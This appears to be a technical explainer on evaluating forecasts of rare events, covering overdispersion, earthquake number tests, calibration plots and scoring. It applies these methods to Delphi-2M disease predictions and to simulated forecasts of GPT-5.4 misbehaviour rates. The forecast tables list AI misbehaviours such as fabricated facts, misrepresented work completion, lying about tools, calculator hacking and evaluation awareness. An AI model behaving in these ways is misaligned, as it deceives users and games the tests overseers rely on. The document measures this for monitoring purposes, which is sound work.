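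| Occurrences needed | New kinds allowed for | Expected events at the threshold | Threshold per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.3 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1 | 15.7 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 10 | 20.0 | 2.86 |

Most of the increase comes from requiring ten occurrences. When the audit requires ten of each kind, allowing for ten kinds raises the threshold by only about a quarter.

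The audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. Under these assumptions, that is evidence against any new kind occurring at a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 or more in those two weeks. A rate just below that would still produce more than 28,000 events in a billion replies.

### Why real counts scatter more than Poisson

Events often come in groups. Suppose the 16 events in the first example came from 4 users, each of whom received 4 bad replies by repeating a request. The analyst then has only 4 independent observations. The exact interval for 4 groups is 1.09 to 10.24, which corresponds to 4.4 to 41 events and a ratio between 0.9 and 8.2. This range includes 1, so the forecast might have been accurate.

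The underlying rate can also change from week to week. Williams and colleagues found that in OpenAI's earlier deployments, the median variation within a deployment exceeded the median change between models. Above the 75th percentile the order reversed, so the largest shifts were between models. Besides the changes to the models' instructions, small weekly counts probably explain some of the variation within deployments. In a sample of 200,000 conversations spread over 14 weeks, a misbehaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear only once or twice a week.

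The negative binomial distribution allows for this extra scatter, which statisticians call overdispersion. It describes a Poisson count whose rate varies according to a gamma distribution. If the expected count varies with mean μ and variance αμ², the count itself has a variance of

μ + αμ²

The μ term in the variance is ordinary Poisson scatter, and α measures the extra variation. When α is zero, the distribution is Poisson. An analyst can estimate α from earlier periods with equal exposure by subtracting the mean count from the variance of the counts and dividing by the square of the mean. If weekly counts have a mean of 20 and a variance of 120, α is (120 − 20)/400, or 0.25, so the standard deviation of the underlying rate is half its mean.

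With α at 0.25, the probability of 16 or more events when the forecast is 5 rises from 0.007% to 0.9%. The sample sizes in the table also become too small. The relative error of a count is √(1/μ + α), so the standard error of a long-run rate estimated from a single period stays above 50% however many replies the period contains, and reducing it further requires more periods.

The detectable-rate threshold has the same limitation. If a new kind of misbehaviour had a long-run rate of 2.86 per 100,000 but its rate varied from fortnight to fortnight, with α = 0.25, the chance of seeing fewer than 10 events in the sample would be 16%, compared with 0.5% if the rate were constant.

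Block resampling does not require choosing a distribution. The analyst divides the data into blocks large enough to keep related events together, such as whole weeks or all the replies to one user, then draws blocks at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data. The ratio is recalculated, and the process is repeated thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting ratios form the interval. Alim (2026), in *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts*, used five-week blocks and 100,000 repetitions, keeping all regions together within each week. The method needs many blocks, and it cannot reveal variation over periods longer than the data cover. For example, two weeks of chatbot traffic cannot show how much rates change from month to month, even if the data include many users.

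### The number test in earthquake forecasting

Seismologists have dealt with overdispersion for decades because earthquakes trigger aftershocks. *Statistical Distributions of Earthquake Numbers* (2009) explains that this branching process can produce a negative binomial distribution. Seismologists can instead remove the aftershocks before counting, but *Earthquake Number Forecasts Testing* (2016) argues that the removal procedures rely on ad hoc rules and give different results.

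The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international project, uses a number test to compare a forecast with the observed count. The test calculates two probabilities under the forecast:

δ₁ = P(at least as many events as observed)

δ₂ = P(at most as many events as observed)

A very small δ₁ means the forecast was too low, and a very small δ₂ means it was too high. For 16 events against 5 expected, the Poisson version gives δ₁ = 0.00007.

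*Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) points out that the original test checks the forecast mean and the Poisson assumption together, so a failure doesn't show which one is wrong. In an Italian experiment, several forecasts failed under a Poisson distribution but passed under a negative binomial one. However, *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) reports that the choice of distribution changed the result only in borderline cases.

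Overdispersion can matter far more for rare extremes. Alim tested weekly earthquake forecasts for 17 areas of the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains. One set came from a Poisson version of ETAS, a standard model in which each earthquake temporarily raises the rate of others. It predicted 123.8 earthquakes in the test period, and 121 occurred. But it predicted only 0.72 cases of an area having three or more earthquakes in a week, and there were six. Checking only the total would have missed this problem. Adding a single dispersion parameter raised the predicted number of cases to 4.45, which is consistent with six. A neural network that estimated a separate dispersion for every area and week did no better than this single parameter.

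If a model can simulate whole sequences, its simulations give a predicted distribution of counts. Stockman, Lawson and Werner used this approach in *EarthquakeNPP* (2024) to test neural point processes, which are sequence models that predict the times and places of events. They compared five such models with ETAS on Californian earthquakes, and none outperformed it. They could not run the number test on three of the five because those models generated sequences too slowly.

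At the start of each test day, the researchers simulated the next 24 hours 10,000 times with each of SMASH, DSTPP and ETAS. They then checked whether the observed count fell in the extremes of the simulated counts. At the 5% significance level they used, a correct model should pass on about 95% of days.

| Earthquake catalogue | ETAS | SMASH | DSTPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 95.8% | 86.2% | 86.7% |
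| Southern California | 92.6% | 69.6% | 27.4% |
| San Jacinto fault | 95.4% | 81.7% | 85.7% |
| Salton Sea | 93.6% | 75.8% | 87.7% |
| San Jacinto fault, including smaller earthquakes | 88.3% | 69.3% | 0.5% |

DSTPP consistently predicted too few earthquakes, while SMASH sometimes predicted too many and sometimes too few. Stockman and colleagues suggest that training partly explains these errors, because both models learn to predict the next event but the test requires a full day's sequence. Small errors at each step can add up over a day. This is also a reason to check the event counts in Delphi-2M's simulated futures separately from its next-event rates.

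A high pass rate can hide failures on the days that matter most, those with the most earthquakes. All three models struggled on these days, which are too few to lower the pass rate much. A high pass rate can also hide a forecast that is slightly wrong on most days but rarely wrong enough to fail. To detect these smaller errors, the researchers also looked at where each observed count fell within its simulated distribution. For a correct model, these positions should spread evenly from 0 to 1 over many days. By this measure, DSTPP did better than ETAS on three of the five catalogues, despite passing on fewer days. The comparison is imperfect because daily counts are whole numbers and often very small, so their positions cannot spread perfectly evenly.

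### Testing a thousand categories

Delphi-2M predicts rates for 1,256 diseases. If every rate were right and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 63 rates would still fail by chance, so it would be a mistake to list those diseases as the model's weak points.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 1,000 categories, it lowers 0.05 to 0.00005. Observing 16 events when 5 were expected has a two-sided Poisson p-value of 0.00014, so the prediction would no longer fail. For OpenAI's 20 categories, the level is 0.0025, and the same prediction would fail under a Poisson distribution but pass under a negative binomial with α at 0.25.

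Correcting for the number of categories tested makes real errors harder to find. Suppose the forecast implies 5 events but the true rate is twice as high. A single test at the 5% level rejects the forecast at 11 or more events, and has a 42% chance of finding the error. With the correction for 1,000 categories, rejection requires at least 17 events, and the chance of finding the error falls to 3%.

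When the purpose is to find diseases worth investigating, a few false alarms are acceptable. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits their expected share among the categories that fail. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The threshold for each is its position in the list times the accepted share, divided by the number of tests. The analyst then finds the last p-value that is no greater than its threshold, and the category with that p-value fails along with all those before it. With 1,000 categories and an accepted share of 10%, the 50th p-value has to be 0.005 or less for 50 categories to fail, and about five of those would be false alarms.

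The analyst can judge the model as a whole by counting the failures, without deciding which are real. If 150 of 1,000 categories fail at the 5% level, many of the forecasts are probably wrong. But the categories are not independent, because a change in coding rules can shift the counts for dozens of diseases at once. Pooled scores also avoid judging each category separately, by combining them all into one comparison between forecasting methods.

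Repeating the test on new data is often the most convincing check. *Prioritizing Emergency Medical Conditions for Health Policy Using a Stepwise Treatable-Death Framework*, a Korean study of deaths by condition, region and year, defines an excess as recurrent if it appears in at least three of five years. If each year has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm and the years are independent, an accurate forecast would meet this rule by chance about once in 6,600 cases. Repeating the test takes time, however, and the rule misses a disease whose rate jumps for only one year.

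## Plotting and fitting many rates on a logarithmic scale

A calibration plot shows whether a model's errors depend on the size of the rate, and a regression measures that dependence. For example, a model could be right about common diseases but predict rates ten times too low for rare ones. Testing a thousand rates one at a time can show that too many are wrong, but not that the errors follow such a pattern.

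### Drawing the plot

The horizontal axis shows the predicted rate and the vertical axis shows the observed incidence, both on logarithmic scales and in the same units. Correct predictions fall on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. A point's vertical distance from the diagonal is the logarithm of its observed-to-expected ratio. In the GPT-5.4 forecasts, the point for calculator hacking is 1.3 orders of magnitude above the diagonal (a 21-fold error), and the point for fabricated facts is 0.4 orders of magnitude above it.

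For deployment simulation, each kind of misbehaviour can be plotted as one point, but Delphi-2M predicts rates for individuals, so the analyst has to group similar predictions into bins. Boundaries at equal ratios, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 per million, make the bins equally wide on the logarithmic scale. The analyst should choose the boundaries before looking at the outcomes.

The analyst should plot each bin at its average prediction, weighted by exposure, rather than at its midpoint. In a bin from 10 to 100 per million, most people may have predictions near 10, with an average of 20. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 32, so plotting the bin there would make a correct model appear to over-predict by a factor of 1.6. The average must be arithmetic because the expected number of events is the sum of the predictions. If two equal groups have rates of 10 and 100 per million, the expected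 combined rate is their arithmetic mean, 55. Plotting that rate against the average on the logarithmic scale, 32, would make a correct model appear to under-predict by a factor of 1.7.

Every point also needs an interval, which the analyst can calculate from its event count, as for a single rate. About eight events are enough to estimate a rate to within a factor of two, so bins with fewer expected events provide little information. Wider bins contain more events but can hide an error that changes direction within a bin.

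### Bins with no events

An analyst who takes logarithms of the observed rates may drop the zeros without noticing. Dropping them makes low rates look under-predicted even when the model is perfect.

The size of the effect follows from the Poisson distribution. If the expected count is μ, the probability of at least one event is 1 − exp(−μ). Zeros add nothing to the total, so dropping them raises the average count to μ/(1 − exp(−μ)). Dividing by μ gives the apparent observed-to-expected ratio, 1/(1 − exp(−μ)). The table applies this formula to a model that predicts many diseases correctly, with a million person-years of exposure for each disease.

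| Predicted cases per million person-years | Share of diseases with no cases | Apparent ratio after dropping them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 37% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 14% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 1.01 |

Observed rates below one case per million person-years cannot appear, so the points at the left of the plot level off at that height instead of following the diagonal down. A reader could easily mistake this leveling off for a fault in the model.

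The analyst can instead show a zero as an open marker on the bottom edge of the plot, with a line up to its upper limit of about three divided by the exposure. The analyst can also merge neighbouring bins until each has enough expected events. The merging rule should use expected counts, because merging or discarding bins by their observed counts again selects on chance. Adding half an event to every count keeps the zeros on the plot but inflates low counts. With 0.1 expected events, the average count becomes 0.6, which is six times too high.

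### Why deciles hide rare events

Medical researchers usually sort people by predicted risk and divide them into deciles, which are ten groups of equal size. John, Kim and colleagues (2024) describe this as the typical display in *Comparison of deep learning and conventional methods for disease onset prediction*. Equal-sized groups suit common events. For example, Waxler and colleagues used them to show that Comet was well calibrated when predicting how many office visits, emergency visits and hospital admissions each patient would have.

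For a rare disease, most deciles contain almost no cases, and the top decile can combine very different predictions. This example covers a single disease among a million people over one year.

| Predicted rate | People | Predicted cases | Observed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 500,000 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 150,000 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 45,000 | 45 | 70 |
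| 1 in 100 | 5,000 | 50 | 25 |

The top decile contains everyone in the last two rows and 50,000 people from the row above. It has 100 predicted and 100 observed cases, so the decile plot shows perfect agreement. Logarithmic bins would show that the model predicts twice as many cases as were observed for the people at highest risk, and too few for the next group. The lower eight deciles together have only 3.5 predicted cases, and all eight would fall within the first hundredth of a linear axis that reaches 1 in 1,000.

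Logarithmic bins don't add information about the rarest predictions either. In the first row, the expected number of cases among half a million people is only 0.5. But an interval on that row's point would show the uncertainty clearly, whereas a decile plot puts the point in a corner where it appears to agree with the diagonal.

In the data that John and colleagues used from Columbia University's medical centre, 21 of 45,765 patients aged 45 to 65 developed lung cancer within three years. That is about two cases per decile, which leaves little evidence for checking calibration within each one. To compare many models, the researchers summarized calibration as the average absolute difference between predicted and observed risk. In their largest lung cancer group, about 0.1% of six million people developed the disease, so a model that doubled everyone's correct risk would have an average error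 of only 0.1 percentage points. In the same database, 3.9% of people developed dementia over five years, so the same mistake would give an average error of 3.9 points. By this measure, logistic regression and a decision-tree method were generally better calibrated than a transformer and another neural network, but a small value for lung cancer doesn't rule out a large multiplicative error.

*Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) evaluates a transformer that predicts complications from blood tests. When the predictions were split into ten equal-sized groups, they mostly followed the diagonal, where predicted and observed rates match, with slight over-prediction at the top. Most predictions were between 0 and 0.2, and risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 are almost indistinguishable on that scale. The researchers had already adjusted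 the predictions with Platt scaling, which refits a model's outputs to observed outcomes. After the adjustment, two simpler models were as well calibrated as the transformer, although the transformer ranked patients better.

### How Delphi-2M's calibration was checked

Shmatko and colleagues used logarithmic bins for their main check. For each disease, they treated men and women separately and worked in five-year age bands:

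1. They identified everyone who received the diagnosis within the band.
2. For everyone else, they randomly selected one control point in the same band.
3. They took the model's prediction from the preceding entry in the person's record, provided that it was less than a year old.
4. They sorted cases and controls into bins of predicted yearly incidence, from one in a million to 1.
5. In each bin, they divided the share of cases by five to get a yearly rate.

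They describe the bins as having "multiplicative increments of log₁₀(5)". This presumably means each boundary is five times the last, which gives about nine bins.

For example, a bin from 0.0006 to 0.003 might contain 60 cases and 4,940 controls. The observed rate is 60/5,000/5, or 0.0024 per year, which the analyst compares with the bin's average prediction.

Sampling one moment per control works because a person's prediction changes within the band. Someone who spends four years at low predicted risk and one year at high risk should fall in the low bin 80% of the time, so over many people, the controls in each bin represent the time spent at that level of risk.

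The one-year limit keeps badly outdated predictions out of the check, but it also means the check mostly tests predictions soon after something entered the record. No-event tokens occur once every five years on average, so a person with no diagnoses has an entry from the past year only about 18% of the time. The methods section also leaves unclear whether the control points were random dates or entries in people's records. This matters because entries tend to cluster, so controls chosen from them would meet the limit more often than random dates. If they met it twice as often, the calculated incidence would be half the correct value.

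The article's text describes the match between predicted and observed rates as close but gives no slope or observed-to-expected ratio. For any one disease, the lowest bins provide little evidence of whether the predictions are accurate. The 100,639 participants held out for validation supply at most about 250,000 person-years per sex in one age band. Even if all those person-years were in a bin with an average predicted rate of two per million person-years, only half a case would be expected.

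The researchers used deciles for a separate check in the long-term test, which left a year's gap before counting. They included only diseases with at least 25 cases, so the rarest averaged 2.5 cases per decile. Like dropping zeros, this rule selects diseases by their observed count. A disease with 20 expected cases would reach 25 about 16% of the time. When it did, it would average 27 cases, so a correct prediction would look 1.4 times too low. The rule makes no difference for diseases with hundreds of cases.

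For the Danish data, the article's text reports how well the model ranked people by risk, but not its calibration. The test covered 0.96 million new diagnoses across 796 disease codes. The model mostly ranked people well for the same diseases in Britain and Denmark, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two countries' AUCs. These results don't show whether the predicted rates were accurate for Danes, and differences between the two countries' records could easily make them wrong.

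Independent work in 2025 and 2026 has done little to settle the question. In *From Data to Diagnosis* (2025), an article for the Dutch statistical society VVSOR, Mark van de Wiel criticizes the evaluation of Delphi-2M. He could not tell whether the ten-year test for diabetes excluded people who developed it earlier, an exclusion that would make the task harder. He also suspects that the intervals around the AUCs are too narrow because they rest on a doubtful assumption of independence. He mentions that another statistician, Maarten van Smeden, has raised the issue of miscalibration for rare diseases, but gives no measurements of it.

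Other researchers have reused the model for different purposes. *Marrying Generative Model of Healthcare Events with Digital Twin of Social Determinants* (2026) compares Delphi with a new model on UK Biobank data, using AUC and F1, a score for how well a model identifies diagnoses. Neither measures whether the predicted rates are too high or too low. *Engineering FAIR Privacy-preserving Applications that Learn Histories of Disease* (2026) describes a version of the Delphi-2M code that runs in a web browser, so health data can stay on the user's device. This version is easier for outsiders to run, but checking calibration also requires data on many people whose later diagnoses are known.

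### Fitting a slope and an intercept

A regression can summarize a plot in two numbers. For counts of rare events, the natural choice is a Poisson regression:

log(expected count) = log(exposure) + a + b × log(λ/λ₀)

Here λ is the predicted rate and λ₀ is a reference rate that the analyst chooses. The log exposure is an offset, a term whose coefficient is fixed at 1, so doubling the exposure doubles the expected count. The regression estimates the intercept a and the calibration slope b as the values that make the observed counts most probable.

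The fitted rate is λ₀ × exp(a) × (λ/λ₀)ᵇ. Dividing it by λ gives the observed-to-expected ratio at any predicted rate:

ratio = exp(a) × (λ/λ₀)ᵇ⁻¹

At the reference rate, the ratio is exp(a). If the slope is 1, the ratio is the same at every rate, so any error in the model's predictions is a constant factor. The table shows a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of 0, with a reference rate of 1 in 1,000.

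| Predicted rate | Fitted observed rate | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 4 in a million | 4.0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 in 100,000 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.6 in 10,000 | 1.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.63 in 100 | 0.63 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.4 in 10 | 0.40 |

Even a slope of 0.8 means that the predictions are too spread out over this range, with fourfold under-prediction at the lowest rates and 2.5-fold over-prediction at the highest.

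Dividing by λ₀ is called centring the predictor. Without it, the intercept applies at a predicted rate of 1 per person-year, far above any rate in the data. In the example, the uncentred intercept would be −1.38, an observed-to-predicted ratio of 0.25. A reader might conclude that the model predicts four times too many events, although it is exactly right at 1 in 1,000. Changing the unit to events per 100,000 person-years would move the ratio from 0.25 to 2.5, though the model is the same. Choosing a reference rate in the middle of the data and stating it with the result avoids this confusion. It also makes the estimates of a and b less dependent on each other.

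If the analyst fixes the slope at 1 and fits only the intercept a, exp(a) equals total observed events divided by total predicted events. Statisticians call this intercept calibration-in-the-large.

A model can look well calibrated by its slope alone even when its calibration-in-the-large is poor. *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) tested a model that detects a weak heart from electrocardiograms. Among 4,092 patients, its average predicted probability was 28.4%, but only 8.72% had the condition. The slope was 1.06, close to the ideal of 1. The study used logistic regression, which works with odds instead of rates and suits common outcomes. The calibration-in-the-large was −2.01, meaning that the actual odds were about 13% of the predicted odds.

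A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close together. In *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026), a model predicting who would develop Alzheimer's disease had a slope of 1.72 (95% interval 1.13 to 2.53) in 206 people from a later period than its training data. Real differences in risk were probably larger than the model predicted, but the sample was too small to show by how much.

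Poisson regression needs no special treatment for zeros, because it assigns them a probability and never takes the logarithm of an observed rate. But it gives each category a weight close to its expected number of events, so a disease with 1,000 expected cases gets about a thousand times the weight of a disease with one. A slope fitted to all of Delphi-2M's diseases would therefore mostly describe the common ones. Negative binomial regression reduces this imbalance by using weights of μ/(1 + αμ), where μ is the expected number of events and α measures how much the counts vary beyond what a Poisson distribution predicts. With α at 0.25, a category with 1,000 expected events has a weight of 4.0 and a category with one has a weight of 0.8.

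The fitted line also assumes that the error changes steadily across the range. A model that under-predicts at both ends and over-predicts in the middle could have a fitted slope of 1, so the regression should not replace the plot.

### How noisy forecasts flatten the slope

Random error in the forecasts lowers the fitted slope, even if the forecasts are too high as often as they are too low. Some of the lowest forecasts are low only because of this error, and the events they describe usually turn out to be more common than predicted. Some of the highest forecasts are likewise high only because of error, and their events tend to be less common than predicted. Random error in the observed counts does not change the slope on average, but it makes the slope less certain.

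If the logarithms of the true rates and the errors both follow normal distributions and are independent, the slope is

variance of true log-rates / (variance of true log-rates + variance of errors)

If the standard deviation is one order of magnitude for the true rates and half an order of magnitude (about a factor of three) for the errors, the slope is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. This is the same slope as in the table above, but without any systematic error.

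Forecasts based on counts can easily be this noisy at the low end. The roughly 63,600 futures that Shmatko and colleagues simulated cover at most 318,000 person-years at ages 70 to 75, so a disease with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would appear about three times. Forecasts for more common diseases are much less noisy, so the flattening mainly affects the low end, and the plot bends there instead of tilting evenly. Forecasts of zero are also a problem because zero has no logarithm, but the half-event adjustment in OpenAI's simulation prevents them.

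An analyst can measure the effect of this noise by running the simulation twice, on separate samples from the same source, and regressing the counts from the second run on the rates from the first. The model is the same in both runs, so a slope below 1 can only come from sampling noise. If the comparison with real events gives a similar slope, sampling noise could explain it without a fault in the model. The low forecasts are still too low on average, and anyone who plans with them should allow for this.

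### Errors that cancel when categories are combined

A plot that combines all diseases can look good even when the prediction for each one is poor. If a model predicts 100 cases each of two diseases, but 150 cases of one and 50 of the other occur, a bin that contains both shows 200 predicted and 200 observed. Plotting the two diseases as separate points would reveal the errors.

Errors within a disease are harder to notice. Suppose a model correctly predicts the average rates of three diseases, which are 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. For each disease, it predicts a third of the average rate for three quarters of people and three times the average for the rest, but both groups actually have the same risk. The slope of observed against predicted rates is therefore zero within each disease, and the differences the model predicts between people don't exist.

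On a combined plot, the six points still follow the diagonal because the diseases' rates differ by much more than the prediction errors. A straight line fitted to the points with equal weights has a slope of 0.92. A Poisson regression with the same number of people for each disease gives a slope of about 0.5, because almost all the events come from the most common disease. Neither slope reveals that the model's predictions contain no information about individuals.

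The remedy is to plot each disease separately and give each its own intercept and slope in the regression. Most of Delphi-2M's 1,256 diseases have too few cases to estimate their slopes precisely. A multilevel model handles this by estimating the typical slope and how much slopes vary between diseases, and pulling the least certain slopes towards the typical one. Deployment simulation would allow such plots only if the researchers also forecast separate rates for different kinds of conversation.

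Splitting a plot by a feature of the data can reveal other errors. In UK Biobank, 93% of septicaemia diagnoses come from hospitals, and Delphi-2M predicts septicaemia at eight times the rate for people who have any other hospital record. Poorer health explains some of that difference, but Shmatko and colleagues found that the model had also learned which participants were missing hospital data. Separate curves for people with and without hospital records would show whether the eightfold difference matches the recorded cases. Both curves could follow the diagonal in UK Biobank, because the same gaps affect the predictions and the outcomes, but depart from it in a country with complete hospital records.

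## Scoring forecasts and comparing them with simple baselines

A calibration plot shows where a set of forecasts goes wrong. To decide whether one method beats another, or beats the assumption that nothing will change, an analyst also needs a score that summarises the errors. Different scores can favour different methods on the same data, because some depend mostly on common events and others on the largest errors.

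### Absolute gaps

Expected calibration error is the usual score for classifiers. The analyst sorts predictions into bins, takes the absolute gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. For forecasts of whole categories, each category can serve as a bin.

Calibration error mostly reflects accuracy on common events and is barely affected by errors on rare ones. If a model predicts a rate of 1 in 1,000 for an event that happens 1 time in 100,000, the forecast is a hundred times too high, but the calibration error is only 0.001 − 0.00001 = 0.00099, which looks excellent.

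### Ratios

There are three common ways to combine multiplicative errors across categories:

- The median gives the error of a typical category. It ignores how bad the worst errors are, so a 20-fold miss and a 2,000-fold miss have the same effect.
- The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the errors and converts the result back to a factor. On this scale a 16-fold miss counts four times as much as a twofold miss.
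- The root-mean-squared log error squares the logarithms before averaging and takes the square root afterwards. A 16-fold miss then counts 16 times as much as a twofold one, so this score favours methods that avoid large misses.

A ratio is undefined when either rate is zero. Williams and colleagues therefore apply Jeffreys smoothing, (K + ½)/(N + 1), to the observed rates as well as the forecasts, which it keeps above zero. This is equivalent to adding half a bad reply and half a good one to the sample. The more familiar Laplace smoothing adds one of each, which distorts small counts more.

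Smoothing makes the ratio finite, but at very low counts the result depends partly on the sample sizes. Suppose neither 200,000 simulated replies nor 700,000 real ones contain an event. The smoothed rates are 0.25 and 0.07 per 100,000, so the multiplicative error is 3.5 only because the sample sizes differ.

Forecasts can also have an average log error of zero and still get the total badly wrong. Suppose two groups of 100,000 people have rates of 1 and 100 per 100,000, and a model predicts 10 for both. The prediction is ten times too high for one group and ten times too low for the other, so the log errors cancel, but the model predicts 20 cases and 101 occur. It predicted the geometric mean of the two rates, 10, but the total depends on the arithmetic mean, 50.5. Dividing the larger of the predicted and observed rates by the smaller avoids the cancellation, since both groups then score 10.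 A model fitted to minimize squared log error would still predict 10, however, so anyone who needs totals should check the observed-to-expected ratio separately.

### Correlation

The log-scale correlation measures how closely the logarithms of the forecasts and the observed rates follow a straight line. It doesn't depend on the line's height or how steeply it rises, so multiplying every forecast by ten leaves the correlation unchanged.

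It also depends on how widely the true rates vary. If the true log-rates have a standard deviation of s and the forecasts add independent errors with a standard deviation of e, the correlation is

s / √(s² + e²)

When s is two orders of magnitude and e is one, the correlation is 0.89, even though a typical forecast is wrong by a factor of ten. Forecasts can therefore correlate strongly with outcomes just by distinguishing common events from rare ones.

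### Likelihood

For their formal tests, Williams and colleagues used the binomial negative log-likelihood. If the forecast is p and K of N real replies contain the event, the score per reply is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

with natural logarithms. A lower score means that the forecast made the observed count more probable. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true rate. It also handles observed counts of zero without smoothing, provided that the forecast itself is above zero.

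For rare events, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the score is approximately p − θ log p, where θ is the observed rate. It is lowest when p equals θ. The extra cost of any other forecast is

θ × (x − 1 − log x)

where x is p/θ. The cost of a given multiplicative error is therefore proportional to how common the event is.

| Forecast wrong by a factor of | Cost if too low | Cost if too high |
|---|---|---|
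| 1.5 | 0.07θ | 0.09θ |
| 2 | 0.19θ | 0.31θ |
| 10 | 1.40θ | 6.70θ |

If the true rate is 300 per 100,000, a forecast of 200 loses about 22 points per 100,000 replies. If the true rate is 3, a forecast of 0.3 loses only 4, although it is ten times too low. For the same true rate, forecasts that are too low also lose fewer points than forecasts that are too high by the same factor, even though a developer deciding whether to release a model would usually worry more about the low ones.

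### The GPT-5.4 forecasts

The table gives Williams and colleagues' 20 final forecasts for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies. The previous rate is GPT-5.2's observed rate, which the previous-rate baseline assumes will continue. The last column is the simulation's likelihood score minus the baseline's, multiplied by 100,000, so a positive number means the baseline did better.

| Category | Observed | Simulation | Error | Previous rate | Error | Score difference |
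|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 2.53 | 267.7 | 1.20 | +99.6 |
| Misrepresented work completion | 259.1 | 281.2 | 1.09 | 256.0 | 1.01 | +0.9 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 246.8 | 339.0 | 1.37 | 244.0 | 1.01 | +13.8 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 1.04 | 65.0 | 3.18 | −97.4 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 1.20 | 88.7 | 1.24 | −0.8 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 1.74 | 56.0 | 1.13 | +7.6 |
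| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 1.55 | 17.9 | 2.18 | −6.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 20.7 | 11.0 | 3.20 | +57.0 |
| Claimed real-world experiences | 34.5 | 15.4 | 2.24 | 49.0 | 1.42 | +6.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 32.1 | 10.6 | 3.03 | 12.6 | 2.55 | +3.4 |
| Needless confirmation | 17.6 | 22.6 | 1.28 | 45.0 | 2.56 | −10.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.00 | 25.0 | 1.57 | −1.9 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 1.19 | 11.4 | 1.20 | 0.0 |
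| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 1.56 | 7.2 | 1.71 | −0.4 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 1.05 | 13.3 | 1.17 | −0.1 |
| Claimed background work | 8.3 | 12.1 | 1.46 | 16.0 | 1.93 | −1.6 |
| Mental health | 5.2 | 3.1 | 1.68 | 3.5 | 1.49 | +0.2 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 3.54 | 0.9 | 5.11 | −1.4 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 1.49 | 5.1 | 1.38 | +0.1 |
| Evaluation awareness | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.23 | 10.3 | 4.68 | −4.7 |

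Recalculating the summaries from these rounded rates gives the following results.

| Summary | Simulation | Previous rate |
|---|---|---|
| Observed total divided by forecast total | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| Average absolute gap, per 100,000 replies | 23.7 | 18.9 |
| Log-scale correlation | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Median multiplicative error | 1.47 | 1.53 |
| Geometric mean error | 1.75 | 1.80 |
| Root-mean-squared log error, as a factor | 2.38 | 2.14 |
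| Likelihood cost above a perfect forecast, per 100,000 replies, all categories | 235 | 171 |

The simulation does slightly better than the previous rates on the total, the correlation, the median and the geometric mean. The previous rates do better on the other three measures. None of the simulation's advantages is large enough to show that it forecasts better overall than the previous rates.

Measured as probabilities, the average absolute gaps are 0.00024 and 0.00019, and either would look like near-perfect calibration. A forecast that GPT-5.4 would never misbehave would also look near-perfect, with an average gap of 0.0007.

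The previous rates have a lower root-mean-squared error than the simulation mainly because of calculator hacking, which accounts for 61% of the simulation's squared log error. Without that category, the simulation's geometric mean error falls to 1.53, compared with 1.75 for the previous rates. Excluding a method's worst result after seeing it isn't a fair way to score it, but doing so here shows that the simulation was usually better in the other categories and that one large miss offset this. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest misses to differences between the simulated and live environments.

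The simulation's forecasts were also more often too low (twelve) than too high (seven), and one matched. The geometric mean of the observed-to-expected ratios is 1.48, well above the ratio of 1.18 for the total, because the simulation's forecasts for some of the common categories were too high.

### How common categories dominate the likelihood score

The last column of the forecast table sums to +64.6, which favours the previous rates. Fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking account for 81% of the sum of the column's absolute values. If only fabricated facts were left out, the column would sum to −35.0, which favours the simulation.

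Extremism and sexual content involving minors are arguably more serious than a fabricated fact, but the simulation's better forecasts for them had little effect on the score. For extremism, the simulation was wrong by a factor of 3.5 and the previous rate by a factor of 5.1, a difference that moved the score by 1.4 points. The simulation was also closer than the previous rate for sexual content involving minors, which moved the score by 0.4 points.

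Weighting categories this way makes statistical sense, because chance has less effect on larger counts. But the weights reflect frequency, not harm. An analyst who cares most about rare, serious misbehaviour should report those categories separately or choose weights based on severity before seeing the outcomes.

### The test against previous rates

Williams and colleagues' first registered hypothesis was that the simulation would have a lower average likelihood score than the previous-rate baseline. They tested it with a sign-flip test, which assumes that if the two methods were equally good, each difference in the last column would have been equally likely to have the opposite sign. The 20 differences have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations of signs. The p-value is the share of those combinations with an average at least as favourable to the simulation as the observed average.

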